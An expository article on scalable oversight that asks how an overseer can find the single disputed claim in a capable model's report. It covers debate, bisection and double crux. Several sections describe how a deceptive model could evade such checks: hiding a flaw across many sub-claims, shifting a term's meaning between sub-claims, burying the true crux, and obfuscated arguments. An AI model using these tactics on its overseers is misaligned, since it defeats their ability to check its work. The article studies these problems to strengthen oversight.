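# Finding the exact claim on which a model and its overseer disagree

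## Why an overseer looks for the disputed claim

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Usually, a capable model gives an answer along with the work behind it, and an overseer must decide whether to accept the answer. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model that people already trust. Because there is soon too much work for the overseer to read in full, several lines of research try to break the answer into smaller claims, until the overseer can settle the doubt about the whole answer by checking one claim.

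The amount of material has grown quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the run produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a model writes in, and led to a 166-page report. Translating the proof into a form that a computer can check step by step, and then checking it, took another 17 hours. People were left with a smaller job, which includes confirming that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant.

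Most answers have no such mechanical check. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of ordinary coding agents work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks they had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, and they estimate that a full review would take months. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, note that the recorded reasoning of such systems is usually too long for a person to go through, and that targeted review needs a manageable number of steps.

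Checking one well-chosen claim would take far less work than checking every claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the saving for an idealised case. One party writes out every step of a computation, a second party points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, most of which give the step's location. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits. The proof assumes that both parties have unlimited ability, so the second party always finds the faulty step if there is one. Real models are not guaranteed to find it, which causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

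### A report on a job-training programme

The motivating case of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. A small project of that kind can serve as the example from here on. A model receives the records of a job-training programme and reports that the data show the programme raised the trainees' earnings. It offers four sub-claims in support:

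1. The model cleaned the data correctly.
2. The comparison group, people who did not take the training, was similar to the trainees.
3. The model computed the statistics correctly.
4. The result survives other reasonable choices of method.

The overseer is an official who must decide whether to renew the programme. She accepts the data cleaning, the statistics and the choice of method, but doubts that the comparison group was similar to the programme group.

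Economists have had the same doubt for forty years. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared participants in the National Supported Work programme, an American scheme for people with very poor job prospects, with people from two general surveys. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reports that the men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before their training, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. A randomised experiment estimated that the programme raised men's earnings by about $886. The estimates from the survey comparisons varied widely, and many were large and negative.

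The report can be drawn as a decomposition tree, with the main claim at the top and the four sub-claims that make up its decomposition below it. The model can break up each sub-claim again. For example, it might divide "the comparison group was similar" into three more: the two groups earned about the same before the training; they were alike in age, schooling and marital status; and nothing outside the records, such as eagerness to find work, set them apart.

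A branch ends in a leaf when it reaches a sub-claim small enough for the overseer to check directly. Earlier earnings make a good leaf, since she can compare two averages in a table. Imbens and Xu recommend a more careful check, the placebo test, in which the analyst estimates the "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began. The true effect is zero, so any other result suggests that the groups differed from the start. Eagerness to find work is harder to check because no table records it, and further splitting may never produce a sub-claim the official can look up.

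Even if every reasonable method gives the same result (the fourth sub-claim), the comparison group may not have been good enough (the second). When Imbens and Xu restricted their analysis of LaLonde's data to people with comparable records, various modern methods gave similar estimates, but the placebo tests generally still counted against reading those estimates as effects of the training.

The tree also needs an aggregation rule, which determines whether a claim is true given which of its sub-claims are true. In the training report, the main claim is true if and only if all four sub-claims are. This rule fits because the main claim is about what the data show. If the comparison group is poor, the data do not show a gain in earnings, even though the programme may have produced one. Other claims need different rules. Li and colleagues describe a statistical assumption that counts as justified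 if a majority of the published papers in an area support it, so one bad paper usually doesn't change the result.

A tree with four sub-claims at every split and five levels of splitting has 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, whereas a single path from the top passes through five splits and ends at one leaf. The hope that one path could be enough goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper acknowledges that the full reason for an answer is the entire tree, which is too large to show to anyone. It argues that one path still gives evidence about the whole tree if two strong opponents choose the path between them, much as one game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which opening move was best.

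There is some evidence that the results of real analyses depend on a few choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For trading volume, one choice, whether to count dollars or shares, explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates, but for one measure of trading costs the most influential choice explained only 14%. Gao and Xiao then used agents to re-examine ten published papers and found that the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were largely absent from the published text. An overseer who reads only the report may therefore never see the claim she ought to check. A search for mistakes might not find it either. In the experiments of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas drew different conclusions from the same data, in analyses where human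 and AI reviewers found no major methodological errors.

Two standards from the theory of interactive proofs apply to any procedure for finding the right leaf. Completeness means that an honest party defending a true claim can win. Soundness means that the procedure catches a false claim with at least a stated probability, whatever its defender does. An official could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every report, or perfect completeness by accepting every report, so a procedure needs both. For the training report, completeness means that a truthful model with a good comparison group can get its report accepted even against a determined objector. Soundness means that the procedure exposes a bad comparison group at a known rate, even if the model picked its sub-claims to prevent that. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*,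 settle for a checker that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones, because they do not expect people or models to meet either standard perfectly in informal domains.

### Three roles for the overseer

In the training example, the overseer and the model disagree about the comparison group, and the task is to find the crux, the sub-claim that, once settled, would remove most of their disagreement about the report. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) studies a formal version of the overseer's role, in which a person and a model exchange predictions over several rounds until they agree. The role is demanding because the overseer needs her own opinions about the parts of the report.

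An overseer without such opinions can judge between two models. A proposer defends the answer and breaks it into sub-claims, a challenger disputes it and selects the sub-claim to examine next, and the overseer decides who is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the crux as a disputed premise, inference step or sub-question that emerges from the mismatch between two models' arguments. This definition uses the models' disagreement in place of a concern like the official's worry about the comparison group.

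The overseer can also check one model's proof, accepting or rejecting a single solution without hearing from an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this as the common situation once a model is in use, and likens it to consultancy, a debate-research set-up in which one model argues for an answer and takes questions from a weaker judge. In the experiments of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weak judges did much worse with a lone consultant than with a debate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer, and slightly better when it had chosen the right one. A lone consultant has no reason to mention the comparison group, so the official has to think of it herself.

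The models' disagreement is useful to a judge only if it is about a claim she doubts, or at least the claim that contains the error. There are several ways it can be about something else.

Both models may accept the same false sub-claim, such as that a general survey makes a fair comparison group, in which case neither objects and the debate moves on. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. They tested pairs of models on claims with known answers and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Taking the second model from a different family changed the rate of false agreement by about one percentage point or less, and in one comparison raised it slightly. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that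 ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Models that start out disagreeing can also persuade each other of a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models work towards a shared answer, which a weaker model then judged. The pairs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The judge offered little protection, since it adopted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. An official who deferred as readily would drop her doubt about the comparison group as soon as the two models agreed about it.

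The models may instead disagree about a different sub-claim. If they argue over how to treat missing earnings records, a ruling might expose an error in the data cleaning that the official had overlooked, but it would not answer her question about the comparison group.

Sometimes the official is wrong about the comparison group. It was fine, and both models correctly leave it undisputed. To her, their agreement looks the same as that of two models that share a mistake.

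### Four methods and two questions

In a debate that narrows step by step, the challenger picks one sub-claim at each level of the tree until the two models reach a leaf that the overseer can judge. For the training report, the challenger might pick the claim about the comparison group and then the one about earlier earnings, which the official would judge by comparing two averages.

Prover-verifier games train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can reliably sort into correct and incorrect. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the verifier gives the whole solution one score, so the official would learn that the report looks doubtful but not which sub-claim makes it doubtful.

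Each party estimates how likely each sub-claim is, and how much learning whether it is true would change their view of the main claim. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a simple version, in which one person uses another's decomposition, fills in their own probabilities and calculates the resulting probability of the main claim.

An overseer can probe for contradictions by asking a model related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be true. For instance, the model might say that the comparison group earned more than the trainees before the programme, and also that it earned less. At least one of these answers must be false. However, a model whose false answers are consistent with each other will pass this test.

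In all four methods, it matters who breaks the claim into sub-claims. In the training example the model did, and it happened to list the comparison group separately. If it had offered only three sub-claims and covered the comparison group under "the analysis followed standard practice", the official might never have noticed anything to doubt.

The choice of decomposition can also hide the error from an overseer who looks for it. Some decompositions spread a flaw across so many sub-claims that no party can find it with a practical amount of work. Others use ambiguous terms. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that a term can change meaning from one sub-claim to another. In the training report, "similar" could mean similar in age and schooling where the official checks it, and similar in earning power where the conclusion depends on it.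 Each sub-claim might be true on its own reading, so an official who saw only the leaves would find nothing wrong.

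## What makes a claim the crux of a disagreement

In the training report, the obvious candidate for the crux is the claim that the comparison group was similar to the trainees. The official accepts the other three sub-claims, so she would accept the report if she learned that this one was true. If it was false, the model would have to withdraw the report. An official who also doubted the data cleaning would not accept the report even after learning that the groups were similar. Whether a claim is a crux therefore depends on who is disagreeing and what else they believe.

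### Beliefs, computations and arguments

The term "double crux" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes a statement A and another rejects it. In the definition that CFAR published, a second statement B is a double crux if it meets three conditions:

- The two people disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on finding that B was false.
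- The person who rejects A would accept it on finding that B was true.

Taken literally, these conditions let A count as its own crux. CFAR avoids such useless answers by preferring a B that is more concrete than A and easier to investigate. If B is still too vague, the two people look for a C that B depends on, and so on, until they reach a claim they can research or test.

*Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, gives a looser definition, in which B needs only "the potential to influence either of you to change your mind". Sabien also says that the technique has not yet been formally studied, and that people sometimes check B and then find that their belief in A has not changed. People can misjudge their own cruxes, and they often misjudge other people's. Ballantyne's *The Fog of Debate* describes a survey of English professors in California who were divided over which books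 belong in the literary canon. Both camps exaggerated how much they disagreed, and underestimated how much they agreed on the books for an introductory course.

The crux of a disagreement about a calculation can be defined without relying on anyone's account of their beliefs. Suppose two parties start from the same data, follow the same rules and write down every intermediate result, one getting *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₛ and the other *y*₀, *y*₁, …, *y*ₛ. If they agree at the start and disagree at the end, there must be an earliest step *i* at which *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ differ, and that step is the crux. Their results just before it were the same, so they disagree about one application of one rule to one input, and at least one of them has applied it wrongly. Debaters can find this step quickly by bisection, repeatedly halving the stretch of the calculation that could contain it.

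If the model and a challenger calculated different earnings gains from the same records, the first divergence might be an average that one of them divided by the wrong number of people. The judge would only have to redo the division. Her ruling would show that one party's working was wrong, but not necessarily its answer, since a later mistake can cancel an earlier one. This definition does not cover the official's own doubt about whether the comparison group was similar. She and the model could agree on every number and still disagree about that, because no step of the calculation tests it.

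Jiang and colleagues define a crux as a disputed premise, inference step or sub-question, which does cover her doubt. They say that addressing a crux "can" change the models' beliefs, but they do not require that it does. Two models that argued at length about missing earnings records would therefore have a crux even if neither would change its verdict on the report. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. If the models do not, their arguments may be a poor guide to the crux. Sabien warns that a person who wants to win may hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that an opponent wastes time on the others.

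### Why some sub-claim must be in dispute

Sabien argues informally that two reasonable people who disagree must have different underlying beliefs, because otherwise they would agree. A short proof makes this argument exact for a decomposition.

Suppose the main claim has *n* sub-claims, and an aggregation rule *f* turns *n* verdicts, each "true" or "false", into a verdict on the main claim. The proposer's verdicts on the sub-claims are *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and the challenger's are *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ. If both parties apply *f* and *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ for every *i*, they reach the same verdict on the main claim. So if they disagree about the main claim, they disagree about at least one sub-claim or they are using different rules.

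The same argument works at every level of the tree. If the parties dispute a sub-claim but agree on the rule for decomposing it, they must also dispute a claim directly below it. A path of disputed claims therefore runs from the main claim to a leaf, such as the one about earlier earnings.

A disputed sub-claim is not always a crux. If the parties dispute only one sub-claim, settling it guarantees that they agree on the conclusion, because they then agree on every sub-claim. If they dispute several, the guarantee is weaker. If we replace the challenger's verdicts on the disputed sub-claims with the proposer's, one at a time, the conclusion changes from the challenger's to the proposer's, so some single replacement must flip it. But that sub-claim is decisive only after the earlier replacements, and a different one might be decisive if the order changed.

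### When settling one sub-claim is not enough

Suppose the law allows the official to renew the programme if the data show either that it raised the trainees' earnings or that it reduced their welfare payments. The model claims both and a challenger denies both. The official checks the earnings claim and finds it false. The model still recommends renewal, because the welfare claim would be enough by itself. If she had started with the welfare claim and found it false, the model could have relied on the earnings claim instead. Neither claim is a double crux, even though the parties disagree about nothing else.

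A positive finding would have ended the dispute. If the data did show a rise in earnings, the challenger would have to concede, whatever had happened to welfare payments. When the main claim needs both sub-claims, the pattern is reversed:

| Rule for two disputed sub-claims | The one she checks is true | The one she checks is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true | The dispute continues | The main claim is false |
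| Either is enough | The main claim is true | The dispute continues |

The original training report needs all four of its sub-claims, so one false sub-claim is enough to reject it, but an official who doubts two of them must settle both before she can accept it. Other claims need only some of their sub-claims to be true. CFAR mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and advises them to say so and carry on as best they can. If the parties dispute all eight, the overseer needs at least four rulings, since four false sub-claims leave at most four true ones, and the claim needs five. If the first seven rulings are four true and three false, she needs the eighth as well.

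The parties could join their sub-claims into one, such as "the data show higher earnings or lower welfare payments", but that only restates the main claim. A reader's comment on the online post *Death by a Single Cut* makes a similar point. The commenter believes that a friend, Albert, has converted to Christianity, because Albert said so and because another friend, Beth, says that Albert told her. The commenter would still think the conversion probable with only one of these reasons, so neither is a crux. The commenter calls combining them into a single reason "purely artificial", since any set of reasons could be combined that way.

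Looking for something both reasons depend on is more useful. Beth heard the news from Albert, so if Albert was joking with everyone, both pieces of testimony fail. In the renewal case, the model's estimates for earnings and for welfare payments might use the same comparison group. If that group is unsuitable, neither estimate supports renewal, and the official can reject both with one check. She could easily miss this shared dependence in a decomposition tree, where the comparison group would appear once under each branch.

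Small differences in confidence are harder to handle. CFAR counts it as a disagreement if one person thinks a statement is 60% likely and another 90%. Suppose the model gives each of the four sub-claims in the training report a probability of 95%, the official gives each 80%, and both treat the sub-claims as independent. The model then gives the whole report a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and the official gives it 0.80⁴, or about 41%. If a check proves one sub-claim true, these figures rise to about 86% and 51%. The gap shrinks only from 40 percentage points to 35, and proving any of the other three true instead would have had the same effect.

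In this example, the model and the official both think each sub-claim is probably true, yet the model thinks the report is probably right and the official thinks it is probably wrong. The proof does not apply to their yes-or-no answers, because the official's verdict on the report also depends on how confident she is in each sub-claim. The proof does apply if the inputs are probabilities, but then it shows only that the two assign different probabilities to at least one sub-claim. To choose among the sub-claims, she would need to know how much the answer to each is likely to narrow the disagreement, which is called the value of discrimination.

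### Disputes about the rule

The proof leaves open the possibility that the parties agree on every sub-claim and use different rules. An obvious remedy is to write the rule down as one more sub-claim, but Lewis Carroll showed the trouble with this in a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
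- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise grants A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to also grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, then points out that it still needs D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

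A challenger could treat the training report the same way, accepting all four sub-claims and a fifth that links them to the conclusion, then denying that the five together are enough. Adding more sub-claims would never end the dispute. Either the parties have to agree at the start to follow a rule for inferring the conclusion from the sub-claims, or the judge has to apply that rule whether or not they accept it.

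Some disputes about a rule are substantive. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, notes that anyone can make an argument formally valid by adding the premise "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion", and dismisses this as "mere hand waving". He recommends looking for the principle that made the reasons seem sufficient, because it may turn out to be false once someone states it. For example, a challenger might object to the rule that a majority of published papers can justify a statistical assumption, because one careful study outweighs ten weak ones. The parties can argue over this claim about evidence, and an overseer can judge it.

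### Disputes about words

Sometimes the parties seem to disagree about a sub-claim when they differ only over a word in it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. His test has three steps:

1. Bar the parties from using the contested term.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which they still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
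3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has some substance. If there is none, it is verbal, apart from a few special cases.

If two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet, it may be hard to find anything they still disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

The second step requires a test for when one dispute is part of another, and Chalmers's test is close to a double crux. Agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that the original is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the original is false. Chalmers adds that this connection must not depend on the meaning of the contested word. Suppose the official and the model both defer to a government handbook on what "similar" means. A claim about the handbook's wording could then meet all of CFAR's conditions for a double crux, although neither of them would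 learn anything about the trainees by settling it.

When the official and the model stop using the word "similar", they may still disagree about whether the two groups would have earned the same without the training. In that case their dispute is substantive. Or they may agree about everything, including that the groups match in age and schooling but have very different earning power. Their dispute over the sub-claim was then only about a word, but the facts they agree on are enough to reject the report.

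Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, in which people seem to agree only because they use a word differently. Sabien retells an example from the CIA in the 1950s, where Sherman Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent discovered that they had in mind probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%. An overseer is more likely to miss a verbal agreement than a verbal dispute, since nobody has objected. She can still use the test, because asking one party to restate a claim without its key term often clarifies it.

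### Disagreements with no shared way to settle them

Chalmers's test has special cases, in which the parties really do disagree but can't state their disagreement once a word is barred. His examples include the moral "ought". Two people may agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes because they can't be stated in more basic terms.

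Fogelin examines a different obstacle, the lack of a shared way to settle a question. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record book. A deep disagreement comes from a conflict between the parties' underlying principles, which Fogelin calls framework propositions. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and may accept the same facts. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement.

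Suppose the official believes that only a randomised experiment can show that a programme raised earnings, while the model also accepts careful comparisons with people who did not take part. The claim that careful comparisons are enough may well be a double crux for them, but identifying it does not tell them how to settle it. They might still both accept LaLonde's approach of checking such comparisons against an experiment. If they disagree instead about whether the state ought to pay for such programmes, there may be no equivalent test.

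Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that Fogelin has overlooked one way to resolve a disagreement, which is for both sides to suspend judgement. For example, two readers whose equally reliable encyclopedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series should both suspend judgement, and they then no longer disagree. Feldman argues that the same applies to framework propositions. A person's evidence supports the proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and people who compare their evidence can "resolve the disagreement without resolving the issue".

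*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin's pessimism. In the first, framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible. In the second, argument fails because the participants lack common ground. Feldman's reply addresses the first reading, but an overseer has more reason to worry about the second, because she needs a check whose result both parties will accept. Suspending judgement is also a problem for her in a way it isn't for two baseball fans, because she has to decide about the programme. If she suspends judgement on an honest report, she has not accepted it, so the procedure lacks completeness.

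### Agreement without finding the crux

Two parties can also come to agree without finding out where they differed. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their probabilities perfectly on their evidence, cannot agree to disagree. If they start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Sabien takes the theorem to mean that a disagreement is a sign of different information or different reasoning, but it does not follow that the parties will learn what the difference was.

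Scott Aaronson later calculated that such reasoners need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to bring their probabilities within ε of each other, with high probability. For a distance of ten percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits. The amount does not grow with how much the parties know, so when they know a great deal, they never share most of their evidence.

For the training report, suppose the official and the model both start at 60%. The model then runs either a placebo test or a set of alternative analyses, and a good result from either would raise its probability to 90%. It tells the official only that it is now at 90%. If she has no other evidence, and trusts the model to be honest and to reason correctly, she should move to 90% too.

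Real parties also agree when they should not. Feldman points out that some people concede points they ought to defend, and pairs of models can fall into the agreement traps that Jiang and colleagues found. If the official later hears that the placebo test used the wrong year's records, she will not know whether the model's 90% depended on that test.

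## How two debaters narrow a dispute to one step

Two debaters need only narrow their disagreement until a judge can settle it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI models. Two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each model for points its opponent cannot answer.

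### One path through the tree

In the training report, the challenger's two choices lead the official to the leaf about earlier earnings. By then she has read seven sub-claims (the report's four and the three about the comparison group), but she checks only one.

The judge doesn't have to check the other sub-claims, because the challenger had a reason to attack any that were false. The report is right only if all four of its sub-claims are true, so a challenger that knew the data cleaning was wrong could have won by attacking it. The challenger's choice not to attack it is some evidence that the data cleaning was right, though this evidence is only as good as the challenger's ability to spot mistakes.

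The aggregation rule determines which party should pick. Suppose again that the official may renew the programme for either higher earnings or lower welfare payments. If the challenger picked, it could win by choosing a false claim even though the other was true and enough to justify renewal. The proposer should therefore pick the claim it wants to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this idea in a procedure for any claim built from "and" and "or". The party that says the combined claim is true chooses at each "or", and its opponent chooses at each "and", until they reach a fact the judge can look up. A party that is right about the main claim can stay right at every step, whatever its opponent chooses. The judge reads one choice per step, plus the final fact.

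Ordinary questions seldom have such a neat structure. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the average temperatures, because the debate follows one line of argument, and a debater that abandons its line to propose Hawaii instead loses.

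The judge should not stop the debate as soon as she feels sure. After the objection about the passport, she might have felt sure of Alaska because she did not yet know about the expedited service. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting, and describe cases where it might fail. A debater could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and a single line of argument might not be enough to change her mind. Or the dispute might narrow to one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, when the judge doesn't understand most of the lemma's terms. The debaters would then have to keep arguing until they reached an inference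 she could check without understanding those terms.

### Why the tree can be enormous

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting prime numbers to show how far a debate can narrow. For example, suppose the proposer claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. In each round, the proposer must divide its count between the two halves of the range, and the challenger picks the half where the count is false.

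| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | How the proposer divides it | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 from 8 to 11, 1 from 12 to 15 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 from 8 to 9, 1 from 10 to 11 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 8 is not prime, 9 is prime | 9 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total it was split from and that 9 is 3 × 3. The proposer could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but two counts that add up to a false total can't both be true, so the challenger can always pick a false one. Doubling the range adds one round. A debate over all the numbers of up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 rounds, although no computer could go through those numbers one by one.

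Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, and the problems a judge can settle this way form the class PSPACE. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains those where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and so is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

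In Irving and colleagues' analogy, a judge *H* who answers a question *q* alone can settle problems in P. If one model shows her a solution to check, she can settle problems in NP. With two debaters who take turns, the proposer wins under perfect play exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, the proposer can make an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, it can make a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. Each extra exchange lets the judge settle harder problems. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, she can settle every problem in PSPACE.

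The theorem assumes a judge who always applies her rule correctly and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, somebody has to know the true count for 300-digit numbers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect any practical training method to produce models that can solve every problem in PSPACE.

The theorem also does not show why the judge needs two models. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a fast judge of any true claim in PSPACE. But his method needs a precise mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody has one for a person's judgement of whether two groups are similar. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate result still holds when some steps call on a "black box" such as human judgement, while Shamir's does not.

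Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their alternative uses a single prover and works for some computations, including those whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. For these, the judge can rely on spot checks. If it takes errors in more than 1% of the answers to change the conclusion, and the conclusion is wrong, 300 random checks will find an error about 95% of the time. But if the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a judge with no challenger to point out an error may have to check them all.

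### The digit experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Trained on bright pixels chosen at random, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Two debaters who could see the whole image then argued for different digits, one of which was correct, by taking turns to reveal a bright pixel. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. A search program planned the moves for both sides.

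| Pixels the judge saw | Correct with random pixels | Honest debater won, liar could change its digit | Honest debater won, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column reports a demanding test, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. Even so, the honest debater did much better when the liar had to name its digit in advance. Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, an honest debater would need to show a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one.

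The experiment supports the idea that competition can improve the evidence a weak judge sees. It did not test the tree, because neither debater broke a claim into smaller ones and the judge looked at all the pixels together.

### Halving a long calculation

The 2018 theorem would be of little practical use if an honest debater could win only by searching every possible solution. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore sets a stricter standard. An honest debater should be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge should need to do far less work than either debater.

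Their simplest protocol is bisection. Suppose a program adds up the earnings of 1,024 trainees, one per step, and the challenger disputes the total. The program's state is everything it needs to continue from a given point, which here is its place in the list and the running total.

1. The proposer gives the state halfway through, after 512 trainees.
2. The challenger runs the program too. If it gets a different running total at that point, it disputes the first half. If it gets the same one, it disputes the second half.
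3. The proposer gives the state halfway through the disputed half, and the challenger chooses again.
4. After ten rounds, only one step is left. The judge takes the running total before that step, looks up one trainee's earnings, adds them and compares the result with the total the proposer gave.

After every round, the two sides agree about the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about its end. If the proposer's final total is wrong, at least one half of its calculation must be wrong, so an honest challenger always has a half to pick. An honest proposer gives the true states, so its claims about both halves are right and it wins whichever half the challenger picks.

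Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a dispute over a program with *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* rounds, or about 40 for a trillion steps. The proposer needs to run the program only once. The challenger has to rerun parts of it, but the parts keep getting shorter and add up to at most about twice the program's length.

The judge reruns only one step but has to read every state the proposer gave. A judge can manage forty running totals, but perhaps not forty snapshots of a large program's memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this reading in another version, where the judge can cross-examine separate copies of a debater.

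Both sides must have the same program, and it must give the same result every time. Irving and colleagues had described a similar way of halving a simulation and noted that it works only if the simulation is deterministic. If the program made random choices, two correct runs could reach different states halfway, so a difference would no longer be a sign of error.

The challenger must also be able to run the program. If it could only guess which half contained the mistake, finding a single wrong step among a trillion would take 40 correct guesses in a row, a chance of about one in a trillion. An obfuscated argument puts an honest challenger in this position, and a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, tries to prevent that.

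### Steps that need human judgement

Many of the official's questions call for human judgment rather than arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such questions by treating a research project as a program in which a person answers a question at some steps. Their example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, but people will disagree about whether some studies have one. The protocol therefore uses the probability that a randomly chosen person would call a study flawed.

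Two honest runs of such a review could ask different people and end up including different studies, so halving no longer works. The full protocol has the debaters build one shared run, a step at a time:

1. The proposer gives the probability that a person would answer yes, for instance 75% for "this study is flawed".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum, so neither can control the result.
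3. If the result is at most 0.75, the run continues as if a person had said yes. Otherwise it continues as if the person had said no.
4. If the challenger thinks the 75% is wrong, it can stop the run. The judge puts the question to a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

If the challenger never stops the run, the judge accepts the run's final answer. As in bisection, she examines at most one step, but here the debaters go through the steps in order.

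Small errors could still add up over a long project, so the protocol needs a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this limit with a number *K*. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by less than *K*δ. An average over a large population easily meets this limit, because a few changed answers barely move it. A conclusion that depended on whether an odd number of people had said yes would be far more sensitive, since one changed answer would reverse it.

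The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the project, so the method saves effort when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. An honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a proposer with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. The judge can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

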